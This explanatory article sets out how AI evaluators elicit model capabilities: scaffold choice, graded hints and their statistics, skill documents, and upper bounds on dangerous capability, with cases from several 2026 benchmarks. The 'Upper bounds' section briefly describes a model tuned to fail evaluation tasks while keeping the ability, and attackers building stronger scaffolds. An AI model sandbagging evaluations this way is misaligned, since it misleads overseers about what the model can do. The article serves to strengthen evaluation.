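OpenAI's investigation showed that under-elicitation accounted for much of Sol's poor result of 7.8%, which a reader could easily have taken as proof that it reasons badly about anything new. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. An evaluator who removes too much from the scaffold, or never looks for obstacles, may be measuring the obstacles rather than the model's capability. The effect also occurs outside puzzle games. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a comparison of scaffolds on general-assistant tasks, cites a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

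Reading failed trials helps only if the evaluator also checks what the model could see at the time. When a model repeats a mistake, the scaffold may have deleted the turn that showed it was a mistake, even though that turn is still in the complete log. The evaluator can test this by restoring the missing fact to the prompt when the model needs it. When Lencevicius did so in the artificial task, the OpenAI model succeeded every time. This test can only help diagnose the failure, since a prompt with the missing fact restored may give away part of the solution.

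A low token limit or a faulty grader can also make a model look less capable than it is. METR worried that Claude Code might need more tokens (the units in which models read and write text) than simpler scaffolds, so it raised the limit for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million. The time horizon barely changed, so the limit probably wasn't the problem. METR also read trials in which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's own scaffolds, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

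Evaluators should put similar effort into every model they compare. Providers have much more reason to investigate scores that make their models look weak than flattering ones, so obstacles to good performance will tend to disappear first for the companies with the most staff to look for them. Independent evaluators' efforts can also be uneven. Starace reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its main study of time horizons and did less for the others.

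### Upper bounds on dangerous capabilities

When a company wants to show that its model can't help someone break into a power grid, the worst mistake an evaluator can make is to underestimate the model. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, therefore calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities, and lists careful prompts and external tools among the ways to reach that limit.

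Guidelines from METR (2024) explain why a bare prompt isn't enough. Someone may steal a model or get it from an open release, then retrain it or improve its prompts. Even if the weights stay secure, many users will try many approaches, and nobody can confidently predict what the cleverest will achieve. A developer might also have adjusted a model to fail the specific tasks in the evaluation while keeping the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to hide.

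The logic is lopsided, because one success proves that a model can do something, while a failure may only mean that the evaluator used the wrong scaffold. Let $A$ be all the scaffolds that a realistic attacker could build, $T$ the ones that the evaluator tested, and $S_m(h)$ the score of model $m$ in scaffold $h$. If every tested scaffold is one that an attacker could build, then

$$\max_{h \in T} S_m(h) \le \max_{h \in A} S_m(h).$$

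Setting aside chance variation, the best score in testing is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. According to Starace, METR treats its published time horizons as lower bounds. To claim an upper bound, the evaluator has to add a safety margin to the best score and argue that nobody is likely to find a scaffold that exceeds the total.

This changes which hints are acceptable. The timesheet checklist would spoil a comparison of planning ability, but it belongs in the prompt here, as do skill documents and lessons collected on other programs. An outsider attacking an unfamiliar program wouldn't know that the overtime file contains a second copy of the fault, but an employee of the company might, so the evaluator has to specify who the attacker is before deciding whether to include that lesson.

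Hints that give away more than an attacker would know can still be useful, because a model that fails with part of the solution in its prompt is more likely to lack the ability than one that fails without hints. If the model succeeds, the result shows little about what it could do for an attacker without that knowledge, so the evaluator has to repeat the test with less help.

The money spent on a test also matters. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a briefing in which the AI Security Institute says that estimates of a new model's cyber risk should always be interpreted in light of the computing budget behind them. A criminal gang or a government may well spend more on one target than an evaluator spends on a whole benchmark.

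Upper bounds on a model's capability can also become outdated. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that better scaffolds or training methods could make a model much more dangerous after its release, and that a developer probably can't match the efforts of the entire machine-learning research community in a test. It suggests forecasting such improvements and continuing to test as methods change. This is particularly important for models with public weights, because nobody can recall them. Software that improves scaffolds automatically may make the bounds outdated sooner.

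### Matching the condition to the claim

An evaluator who wants to make several of the claims below needs to test models under several conditions and should report a separate score for each. If the budget covers only one condition, the evaluator should choose the one that supports the claim readers are most likely to act on.

| Claim | Condition | Advice the scaffold may contain | What to watch for |
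|---|---|---|---|
| Model A is better than model B at a stated ability | One minimal scaffold for all models, preferably repeated in a second one | None on the decisions in the claim; the same access support for every model | An interface that suits one provider's models |
| A model can do something when its usual memory features work | The provider's general-purpose settings, beside the common scaffold | None on the decisions in the claim | Features that do part of the work; hidden text that nobody can audit |
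| A product performs at a certain level | The provider's own scaffold, in the version on sale | Whatever comes with the product | Readers who credit the model alone |
| An attacker is unlikely to get more than a certain level of help from a model | The best of several scaffolds, after serious elicitation and with a large budget | Anything that the specified attacker could write or find out | Untried scaffolds; bounds that expire |
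| An agent will work in a particular organisation | The scaffold that the organisation will deploy, with its usual human supervision | The organisation's own instructions and skill documents | Test tasks that differ from the real work |

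## Running trials with and without a hint

An evaluator can measure how much a hint adds to a score with an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component and holds everything else fixed. This avoids the guesswork about control groups in the coaching studies, but the difference in scores still needs interpreting. A hint may have no effect because the model ignored it or couldn't carry it out, or because the hint was bad advice.

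### Designing the trial

To test the advice from the timesheet task to search for other copies of a faulty line, the evaluator collects, say, 100 similar repair tasks and runs each one several times with the bare prompt and several times with the advice added. Both conditions use the same tools, step limit, token limit and random seed for generating any task details that vary. The shared seed gives both conditions the same problem, but the model's responses still vary from run to run, so one run per condition isn't enough.

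For each task $i$, the evaluator averages the scores in each condition and takes the difference $d_i$. The estimated effect of the hint is the mean difference over all $n$ tasks:

$$d_i = \bar{Y}_i^{\,\text{hint}} - \bar{Y}_i^{\,\text{bare}}, \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

SE is the standard error and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Pairing the conditions by task keeps variation in task difficulty from obscuring the hint's effect, because a hard task is hard in both conditions. Here $n$ is the number of tasks, not runs, since 300 runs of one task would only measure the hint's effect on that task. If $s_d$ is 30 percentage points over 100 tasks, the standard error is 3 points and the 95% interval extends about 6 points either way. An evaluator who expects a 5-point effect needs more tasks, or more runs of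 each task if most of the spread comes from random variation between runs.

Two conditions show whether the hint matters, but a few more show why:

| Condition | Text added to the timesheet prompt |
|---|---|
| Bare | None |
| Neutral | A paragraph on the history of the payroll program, as long as the hints |
| General reminder | "Make sure that the repair is complete before you submit" |
| Method | "Search the program for other copies of any faulty line" |
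| Part of the solution | "The overtime file has its own copy of the calculation" |

The neutral text is there because any extra paragraph could change the model's behaviour or use up some of its budget. The difference between the neutral and bare conditions is the effect of adding text, and the difference between a hint and the neutral text is the effect of the hint's content. (The evaluator should pad the hints to about the same length.)

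The three hints reveal progressively more. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a template for writing such a series, which is intended for training models but is equally usable in a test. The first level points to the key concept, the second gives more direction on the method, and the third gives substantial guidance but leaves the model to complete the solution. Each level builds on the one before, and none reveals the final answer.

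The evaluator then reads the transcripts, or searches them automatically, to see whether the model did what the hint recommended. For the method hint, the evaluator looks for a search command after the point where the model found the first faulty line.

| | Score rises | Score does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Model followed the advice** | It could use the method but had not been using it | It can't use the method well enough, or the method doesn't help here |
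| **Model did not follow the advice** | Chance, or an effect of the extra text | No evidence about the method |

Two cases from *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, show why the transcripts matter. Some agents got a short description of the main idea behind a published method, without code or settings. In one task, the idea was to train a model that generates artificial experience for another program to learn from. The agent described this faithfully in its plan, but the logs show that its generator never produced anything. The low score reflects a failed implementation, so it is not evidence against the idea. In another task, the agent implemented the suggested method faithfully but ran out of time after 5 of 10 sub-tasks.

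Evaluators often write a hint after reading failed trials, so the hint is likely to fit peculiarities of those tasks. They can fix this by testing the hint on tasks that nobody looked at while writing it. Ideally, they also pre-register the test by recording the hypothesis and the analysis plan before the trials start.

### Three hints for a scientific task

Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) carried out most of this design in *SciResearch-Eval*. Their benchmark gives an agent a simulated plate of unknown material and a simulator of how heat flows through it. The agent can run four heating experiments of its own. It then reports three properties of the plate, such as conductivity, with a range for each that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

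In many tasks, the simulator leaves out some real physics. For example, the plate may contain a glued joint that the simulator does not model. The simulator can still fit the measurements almost perfectly, but with the wrong conductivity. A good scientist would notice the small, patterned errors that remain and look for conditions in which the missing physics has little effect, such as gentle heating.

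The benchmark uses two measures. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the agent's ranges, so an honest agent should score about 95%. The interval score also takes account of how wide the ranges are and how badly they miss. For a range from $l$ to $u$ and a true value $y$, all on a logarithmic scale, it is

$$IS = (u - l) + 40\,(l - y)_+ + 40\,(y - u)_+,$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ means that negative values count as zero. Lower is better. A wide range costs a little, and a narrow range in the wrong place costs a lot.

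On tasks with missing physics, GPT-6 Astra had 94% coverage at its default settings, compared with 62% for Claude Opus 5.5, 56% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 49% for Claude Haiku 5.5. To find out why the three Claude models did so much worse, Weston and colleagues added one of three hints to their prompts:

- **General practice:** check whether the data can determine each property, and treat patterned errors as a possible sign of missing physics.
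- **Wider ranges:** the simulator's own ranges assume that it is right, so estimate how wrong it could be and widen them.
- **Strategy:** find conditions in which the simulator is accurate, confirm that it fits, and use only those data. This is what Astra had done without a hint.

Each model attempted 66 tasks three times with each hint. The table shows the results for the 38 tasks with missing physics. "2.5× better" means the interval score fell by a factor of 2.5, and the points are changes in coverage.

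| Model | General practice | Wider ranges | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 1.4× better, +5 points | No detectable change, 0 points | 2.5× better (95% interval 1.6 to 3.8), +4 points |
| Sonnet 5.5 | No detectable change, −2 points | No detectable change, −1 point | 1.6× better (1.2 to 2.3), 0 points |
| Haiku 5.5 | No detectable change, +3 points | No detectable change, +1 point | 1.8× better (1.4 to 2.5), +7 points |

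The trials included no neutral text, but the hint about wider ranges nearly serves as one here. It is about 60 words long, like the strategy hint, but it changed almost nothing, so the strategy hint probably didn't work just by lengthening the prompt. The result also rules out the simplest explanation for the low coverage, which is that nobody had asked the models to be cautious.

With the hint, the interval scores improved a lot but coverage barely moved, because the estimates moved closer to the truth while the ranges narrowed, and many still missed. Suppose the true conductivity is 0.70 and a model reports a range of 0.77 to 0.81 without the hint and 0.73 to 0.75 with it. Both ranges miss, so coverage is zero either way, but the interval score improves from 1.68 to 0.74. An evaluator who measured only coverage would have thought the hint nearly useless, while one who measured only the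 interval score might have thought the problem mostly solved.

Weston and colleagues had written the strategy hint after studying Astra's runs on the same test tasks, so they pre-registered a second trial with 63 new tasks, 34 of them with missing physics. With the hint, interval scores were 2.2, 1.7 and 1.7 times better for Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and coverage rose by 1, 0 and 4 points. According to the logs, the models followed the advice. The share of runs that included a gentle heating experiment rose from 6% to 93% for Opus, from 41% to 99% for Sonnet and from 6% to 82% for Haiku. Haiku followed the other half of the advice less reliably, basing its answer on a single set of data in only 49% of runs.

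### Not thinking of a method and not being able to use it

A model that fails without a hint may not have thought of the right method, or it may be unable to carry the method out. Breaking the results down by type of missing physics helps to distinguish these. For Opus, the strategy hint had these effects on coverage:

| What the simulator leaves out | Without the hint | With the strategy hint |
|---|---|---|
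| Conductivity that changes with temperature | 73% | 98% |
| A glued joint | 77% | 80% |
| Heat radiating from the front | 70% | 63% |
| Heat lost through the sides | 35% | 32% |

In the first row, Opus could evidently do what was needed once the prompt suggested it, since gentle heating removes most of the problem. For radiation, however, the estimates became more accurate but the ranges still missed the true value. Side losses matter less in short experiments, and a joint affects the temperatures at different depths. The hint mentioned shorter times and sensor placement, but Opus did not turn these suggestions into measurements that worked.

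Opus was able to handle side losses without a hint, but it wasn't using that ability at its default reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Weston and colleagues also ran the models without any hint at higher effort. At the maximum setting, Opus's interval score was 23 times better than at its default (95% interval 16 to 33), and coverage rose from 62% to 93%. One setting below the maximum, coverage was 97%. Side losses are the missing physics in 11 of the 38 tasks, so with coverage this high, Opus must have got most of those right too.

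A model's failure with a hint at one level of effort is therefore weak evidence that it can't do the task. An evaluator should at least repeat the trial with more reasoning before drawing that conclusion. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also improved at maximum effort, by factors of 7.7 and 11. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Muse Glimmer 30B and Gemma 4 31B showed no detectable improvement at their highest settings, but this is a weak test for the first two because they wrote only 1.5 and 1.3 times as much as before.

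Opus wrote a median of 47,000 tokens per run at the second-highest reasoning setting, against 3,500 at its default. At the maximum setting, 33 of 198 runs reached the limit on input tokens and ended without a submitted answer. When the researchers doubled the limit for those runs, 22 of them submitted an answer. A budget that is the same in both conditions can therefore hold back only one of them, so an evaluator should check how many runs in each condition hit a limit.

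At maximum effort, Opus also solved the tasks differently from the way the hint described. It ran a gentle heating experiment in only 18% of runs. More often, it worked out what physics was missing and chose which of its existing data to trust. The strategy hint therefore tested how well Opus carries out Astra's method, which isn't the method Opus finds when it reasons for longer. Weston and colleagues ran the hints only at default effort, so it is unclear whether combining them with extra reasoning would help more than either alone.

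### The same hint for two models

A hint can help one model much more than another. In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol manage two human workers in Cairo by chat. The goal was to build as many USB desk lamps as possible in five shifts with 7,000 Egyptian pounds, and the team built two. Ahmed and Khalil then used the chats and receipts to build a simulation of the first two shifts, also called Memphis. Another instance of Sol plays the workers, the shops and the rest of the city. The score is the number of working lamps that reach the client on time.

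The hint is a page of notes that a previous manager might have left. It names the streets where shops sell parts, explains how to find an electrician to wire them, and warns that suitable stands are scarce. It also lists earlier managers' mistakes, such as rejecting ready-made stands as too expensive and then losing hours on improvised ones.

| Mean lamps per trial | Without the hint | With the hint | Gain |
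|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Sol minus Opus | −1.2 | 4.6 | 5.8 |

The number in the bottom right corner is the interaction, the difference between the two models' gains:

$$(9.2 - 1.0) - (4.6 - 2.2) = 8.2 - 2.4 = 5.8 \text{ lamps}.$$

If the hint helped both models equally, this would be zero. Instead, the hint reverses the ranking. Sol would be far ahead on a benchmark with the notes in its prompt, and Opus would be slightly ahead on one without them.

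These averages come from five versions of the simulated city, each generated from its own seed. Sol ran once per seed in each condition and Opus three times. Sol gained more from the hint than Opus on every seed, by between 4.0 and 7.0 lamps, and a simple 95% interval for this difference, calculated from the five seeds, runs from about 4.1 to 7.5. The reversal is less certain, because the data hardly show that Opus is better without the hint. The same calculation gives an interval of −2.1 to 4.5 lamps for Opus's lead without the hint, and in two earlier versions of the simulator, Sol averaged 1.8 and 2.4 lamps without it, about the same as Opus.

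Opus's results also show why repeated runs matter. Its average gain from the hint was 0.0, 4.6 and 2.6 lamps in its three rounds of trials, so Ahmed and Khalil would have found no effect if they had run only the first round.

Even a precisely estimated interaction would not show that Sol is better at using advice, because Ahmed and Khalil revised the hint twice using runs with Sol and wrote parts of it around Sol's mistakes. Without the hint, Sol tended to reject good stands because they cost more than an electrical part, a mistake the hint warns against. Opus more often failed because it searched two or three districts for stands and never sent a worker to the ones that had more. The hint warns that stands are scarce but doesn't name those districts. A hint written around Opus's mistakes might well have helped Opus more.

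The two models also ran in different scaffolds, Sol in Codex and Opus in Claude Code. Each model kept the same scaffold in both conditions, so this doesn't distort either model's gain, but it could explain part of the difference between the gains. Sol also simulated the world and graded the trials, which could favour it. The simulated electricians always finished on time, unlike the real ones, which made the plan in the notes safer than it should have been. Ahmed and Khalil estimate that each hinted Sol trial would lose only about 0.04 lamps with realistic delays, but 1.2 to 2.3 lamps if delays on the day of collection lasted about two hours.

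A follow-up could separate most of these explanations by writing one hint for each model, based on its failures, and giving both hints to both models in both scaffolds, on new seeds. If Sol still gained more on average, the difference would more plausibly come from the model. The follow-up could also test the page's facts about the city, working method and warnings separately, since the present results can't show which of them Sol needed.

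The better measure of Sol depends on the claim being made. The score of 1.0 is relevant to whether it can find its way in an unfamiliar city, and the 9.2 to whether it can run a job after a proper handover, which is how most human managers start.

### Hints that do little or do harm

In some benchmarks, hints make almost no difference on average. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) tested three agents on 104 questions about messy data spread across several databases. The hints were mostly facts, such as a warning that two databases write the same book's identifier differently. Removing them changed the share of correct answers from 48% to 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 57% to 58% for GPT-5.5 and from 52% to 48% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

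The small averages conceal that hints helped on some tasks and hurt on others. In one dataset on government spending, the hints revealed errors in the contract numbers. Without the hints, the agents didn't discover these errors, made far fewer tool calls and gave wrong answers. But in a question about sales records, the hint described errors that didn't affect that question. One agent had already found the correct answer, and the hint led it to doubt the answer and submit a different one. Without the hint, that agent was right in two of five trials. An evaluator should therefore look at the differences $d_i$ for individual tasks before concluding from an average near zero that a hint does nothing.

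A hint can also do serious harm, even if it contains the solution. In *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), agents carry out 20 research tasks on language models. Each task has a hint based on a reference solution, and an experienced researcher who follows it can get about 80% of the score. With these hints, Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 24.0 to 13.9:

| Area of research | Without the hint | With the hint |
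|---|---|---|
| Designing loss functions | 13.0 | 22.7 |
| Designing rewards | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| Constructing data | 25.5 | 15.2 |
| Filtering data | 30.9 | 16.9 |
| Augmenting data | 22.7 | 1.0 |
| Building scaffolds | 36.6 | 21.0 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the hint helped on tasks where the hard part was finding an idea. In the data tasks, the model with the hint tried to copy a method it couldn't program correctly, while without the hint it chose a simpler one that worked. This explanation is plausible, although the table gives no margins of error and each area contains only a few tasks. A score with a hint isn't necessarily the highest a model can achieve, so an evaluator looking for an upper bound should also run the trials with the bare prompt.

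Vague hints often have little effect. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) restarted six agents from the same 116 saved situations, with the same history and remaining budget in every condition. A reminder to consider how the task's requirements depend on each other changed success rates by between −2.8% and +5.2%. Adding an example, in which a mug has to be heated before it goes on the table, raised one agent's success rate from 41.7% to 58.3% but lowered the strongest agent's from 89.7% to 85.3%. The strongest agent may have had little left to learn from the example, but chance could also explain a drop of this size.

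How much a hint helps depends on the task as well as the model. *MatToolBench* (2026) tests agents on materials science software. Removing hints consistently lowered scores on tasks that involve clicking through graphical programs. The effect was less consistent on one set of database queries, where one model stayed at 70% and GPT-5.4 fell from 85% to 75%, possibly because the models had learned the standard query language in training. In another program, the usual way to draw a figure starts with a keyboard shortcut that opens a script editor. Claude Sonnet 4.6's total score in that program fell from 17 to 5.2 points out of 32 as the prompt gave less guidance. If the shortcut was the main thing missing, the drop reflects not being told how to open the editor more than a lack of skill at drawing figures.

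### Scoring how much help a model needs

Graded hints can show where in a task a model fails. In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the job of a marketing trainee planning an advertising campaign. The agent had to read maps of where potential customers live and pick the advertising channels that reach the most people within a budget. One hint supplied the correct population figures, so the agent didn't have to read them from the maps. Another suggested treating the choice as a knapsack problem, a standard problem of picking the most valuable set of items that fits a limit.

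| Score | No advice on method | Advice to use the knapsack method |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the maps itself | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Agent gets the correct figures | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The agent scored 0.31 with neither hint, 0.62 with the figures alone, 0.85 with the method alone and 1.00 with both. The figures alone add 0.31 and the method alone adds 0.54, but together they add only 0.69, partly because the score can't exceed 1. The value of the figures thus depends on what other help the agent has, since they add 0.31 without the method and only 0.15 with it. An evaluator who added the hints one after the other would have credited each with a different amount depending on the order.

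In a second task, planning an event, a hint with the valid dates and the necessary files raised GPT-4o's score from 0.17 to 0.72. The score stayed at 0.72 after two more hints, including a complete strategy. Since the model had the plan, Fu and colleagues concluded that the remaining failures came from inaccurate calculation. The diagnosis is useful, but it rests on one older model and a single task.

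Educational psychologists have a more systematic version of this method. In the 1980s, Joseph Campione and Ann Brown developed graduated prompting, a form of dynamic assessment, which tests how learners respond to help as well as what they can do alone. A child works on a puzzle, such as continuing a series of letters. When the child gets stuck, the tester gives hints from a fixed list, ranging from general hints to nearly the whole solution. The score is the number of hints the child needs. The tester then repeats the procedure with similar and altered puzzles to see how much of what the child learned carries over.

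Two children who both fail an ordinary test get the same mark, even if one needed only a reminder and the other needed to be told the answer. Campione and Brown found that the number of hints children needed, especially on the altered puzzles, helped predict how much they would later improve, even after accounting for their intelligence test results and starting scores.

For models, the same idea would be most useful on benchmarks that are too hard. If two models both score near zero with the bare prompt, the evaluator can't tell them apart from those scores. But if one starts to succeed after a reminder to check that the repair is complete, and the other only after being told that the overtime file contains a copy, the first needs much less help. The evaluator could report the pass rate at each level of hint, and perhaps the lowest level at which a model passes at least half of its trials.

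Counting hints exactly as testers do with children would be misleading, because models succeed partly by chance. A model that passes a task 30% of the time, with or without hints, has an 88% chance of passing at least once in six attempts ($1 - 0.7^6$). If a tester ran the bare prompt and each of five hint levels once, a hint would often get credit for a lucky pass. Running each of them several times largely solves this problem.

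The evaluator also has to decide whether to give each hint in a fresh trial or after a failed attempt in the same trial. Children remember earlier hints, so testers can't give them a fresh trial. With a model, fresh trials are usually better, because a new hint after a failed attempt also reveals that the attempt was wrong. However, fresh trials cost more, and one continuous trial is better for measuring how well a model responds to a supervisor's corrections.

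Hint levels are not equal units either. The step from a reminder to a method may be much larger than the step from a method to part of the solution, so an average such as "2.3 hints" has no clear meaning. Campione and Brown's scale also assumes that more specific help never lowers performance, but the InnovatorBench results show that for a model it sometimes does. If the pass rate falls from one level to the next, the evaluator should report the pass rate at every level instead of a single level.

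The hardest part of the procedure to copy with a model is measuring how much learning carries over from one problem to the next. A child who needed four hints on one puzzle may need only one on the next, but a model will need the same help again unless the scaffold passes along the lesson from the first task.

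## Testing skill documents and recorded lessons

A scaffold can pass a lesson from one task to the next by storing it as text and loading it later. Stored advice is harder to test than a one-off hint because somebody wrote it before the test, and the meaning of the score depends on what the author had seen by then. General methods and test answers can look much alike in a prompt.

### How stored advice reaches the model

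A skill document is usually a folder built around a file named SKILL.md, which holds a name, a short description and the instructions. According to *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the model at first sees only the names and descriptions of the installed skills. If it judges one useful, it opens the full instructions, and then any scripts or reference files it needs. An evaluator can instead put the whole text into the prompt, but the test then no longer shows whether the agent would have found the advice.

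Many software projects also contain an instruction file for agents, commonly named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. According to *Agent READMEs* (2025), these files cover things like the project's architecture, test commands and coding conventions, so that developers don't have to explain them in every session. Scaffolds load the files differently, so two agents can get different advice from the same project. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven agent systems, describes one scaffold that puts the top-level file in the prompt and adds a subfolder's file only when the model reads something in that subfolder. Another blocks a whole file if any of it resembles an attempt to hijack the agent, and a third also loads rule files written for competing products.

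Playbooks and learning sections hold rules drawn from earlier runs. One prompt in *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) has a model compare successful and failed runs, find the first decision where they diverged, and state the general rule that explains the difference.

### Who wrote the advice, and what they had seen

| Who wrote the advice, and when | What the model contributes | How test information can leak in |
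|---|---|---|
| A person, before the test | Finding the advice and carrying it out | The person has read the test tasks or the grader |
| The model, before it starts the task | The advice and the work | The model can inspect the grader while writing |
| The model, during the task | The advice and the work | The grader comments on unfinished attempts |
| A person or a model, from earlier attempts | The work, and the lessons if the same model wrote them | The earlier attempts were at the test tasks |

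When a person writes the skill document, its advice is supplied strategy, so the score describes an agent equipped with that document. Notes that a model keeps during a task, as in ARC-AGI-3, are part of its own capability if it stays within the task's budget. A skill document that the model writes beforehand is also part of its capability, provided that the model had no information that the bare prompt leaves out and the evaluator counts the computation spent on writing.

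Lessons from earlier attempts are the difficult case. If the model wrote them while working on other tasks, a higher score shows that it can learn from experience, which is a real capability but differs from solving an unfamiliar task unprepared. Lessons from the test tasks leak information about those tasks, such as the fact that the overtime file has its own copy of the calculation. An evaluator can still report such a score honestly by, for example, presenting it as the result of a sixth attempt and counting the first five in the budget.

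The model that writes the lessons may not be the model that failed. In *Fine-Tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills* (Ibrahim, Rozanov and Rei, 2025), GPT-4o read failed runs by two small Qwen models and wrote general rules, such as checking that a container is open before putting something in it. The failures came from training tasks, so the rules revealed nothing about the test, but part of any gain comes from GPT-4o. The researchers then trained the small models on successful runs with the rules deleted from the text. With no rules in the prompt, the trained models reached success rates of up to 91% on household tasks, compared with 79% for the baseline agents.

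### What curated skills add

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks in eight fields, three times with human-written skills and three times without. Contributors had to write the skills independently of the tasks, and reviewers rejected skills that contained answers to a particular task. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

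Figures from this benchmark differ between versions. The survey *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from an early version, in which curated skills raised scores by 16.2 points and skills that models wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3. In the latest version, curated skills raise scores by 16.6 points and self-written ones lower them by 8.1 to 11.5.

Li and colleagues ran three models both in their developers' own scaffolds and in OpenHands:

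| Pass rate without and with skills | Developer's scaffold | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% → 66.5% | 51.5% → 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% → 61.2% | 42.1% → 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% → 60.8% | 33.8% → 52.8% |

Without skills, Claude and Gemini each did about as well in either scaffold, but each gained more from skills in its own developer's scaffold. Li and colleagues report that agents usually opened the relevant skill and that many failures came afterwards. In some scaffolds, agents acknowledged a skill's content but did not use it. As with hints, an evaluator should therefore check both whether the agent opened a skill and what it did with it. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) makes the same distinction between the support a skill describes and the support an agent uses.

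Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalysed 7,554 public trials from June 2026 exports of the benchmark's data and read the code of its tasks, graders and skills. They found that four of six OpenHands prompts the maintainers had extracted from the condition without skills still listed 48 skills built into the scaffold. In the condition with skills, 155 of 184 prompts listed the same 48 before the task's own skills, which may have made those harder to notice.

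In three tasks, the grader enforced a rule or definition that was in the skill but not in the task prompt. One task asks for the distance between an earthquake and the edge of a tectonic plate. The distance over a spherical Earth is about 3,553 km, but the grader accepts only 3,878 km, which comes from a map projection specified only in the skill. Li and colleagues blamed a failed answer of 3,562 km on a wrong coordinate, but it is so close to the spherical distance that the agent may have failed because it didn't use the projection. In another task, the prompt asks for spreadsheet formulas, but the grader reads only saved results, so a workbook with all the right formulas failed until someone recalculated it before saving.

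Skills raised scores on these three tasks by 74.6 points on average. Excluding the three tasks lowers the average gain in Zhang and Long's data from 18.7 points to 16.1, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on them. The undisclosed rules don't account for all of the 74.6 points, since the skills also contain useful methods. To separate the effect of the rules from that of the methods, evaluators would have to put the grading rules in the bare prompt and run the agents again. Zhang and Long wrote such prompts but did not test agents with them.

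They also found leftover placeholder folders in four tasks' skills, with some files that still contained notes to write the real code later. The folders had no detectable effect on scores, probably because agents seldom open files they don't need.

### Apparent harm from skills

In the latest SkillsBench results, 13 of the 87 tasks have lower pass rates with skills than without. Li and colleagues suggest that some skills push agents towards needlessly heavy methods. The losses could also be due to chance, because each combination had only three trials per condition. A model with a 70% chance of success passes all three trials without the skill about a third of the time ($0.7^3 = 0.34$), and a single failure with the skill then looks like harm.

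Zhang and Long tested this by shuffling the labels "with skill" and "without skill" thousands of times and recalculating the differences. After they corrected for testing 83 tasks at once, 26 tasks showed significant gains and none showed a significant loss. The test could have missed some harm, because with three trials per condition, a skill would have to lower a task's pass rate by about 24 points, averaged over 18 combinations, for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Ten trials would lower that threshold to about 13 points. Some of the harm is probably real, because when Zhang and Long selected combinations of agent and task that scored lower with skills in some trials, those combinations also lost 9.9 points on average (95% interval 2.7 to 16.8) in trials they hadn't used for the selection.

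Small samples also make it look easy to choose which skills to load. A rule that skipped a skill whenever an agent scored at least 80% without it appeared to add 2.9 points over always loading the skill. On the shuffled data, where skills had no effect, the same rule appeared to add 4.5 points. These apparent gains came from lucky runs, and on held-out trials the rule added 0.1 points.

### Why another benchmark found almost nothing

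*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from 98 public programming skills and had a model write ten tasks to exercise each one. Four combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task once with the skill and once without. With the skills, the average share of checks passed rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%. By the paper's test, 92 skills had no significant effect, four helped and two did harm.

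With 98 tests at the 5% level, chance alone could produce up to about five significant results, so the six found are weak evidence that any of the skills matter. The trial records make a few of the effects more believable. The most helpful skill added 17.7 points by leading agents to use the configuration library that the tasks expected. In half of the runs without it, agents wrote their own replacement. The most harmful skill lowered scores by 17.0 points, partly because agents followed its templates and put files in the wrong place despite explicit instructions in the task.

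The main reason for the contrast with SkillsBench is probably how each team chose its tasks. SkillsBench reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance and tasks where skills made no measurable difference. The 16.6-point gain therefore measures how much good skills help on tasks selected partly because skills help. Han and colleagues did not filter their tasks this way.

Their prompts also leave less for a skill to add. Each one lists the files involved and the acceptance criteria, and the checks follow those criteria. Models have also seen a lot of programming in training. Software engineering was among the fields that gained least in SkillsBench, at 11.6 points against 28.8 for natural science, although 11.6 is still far more than 0.3. SkillsBench also drew its skills from the top quarter by its own quality rating. Han and colleagues loaded the full text of the skills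 at the start of every assisted run, so failure to open them can't explain the contrast. The two benchmarks differ in all these respects at once, so it isn't possible to say how much each difference contributes.

Some gains come from software packaged with the advice. In *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026), curated skills for investment management raised the average score of eight models from 0.366 to 0.528 on a scale from 0 to 1. The skills included tested programs for optimising a portfolio, which agents without the skills did not have. The score on the simplest kind of portfolio optimisation rose from 0.247 to 0.719, while the score on extracting standard figures from company filings, which needs little calculation, did not improve. A test of the advice alone would give the programs to agents both with and without the advice.

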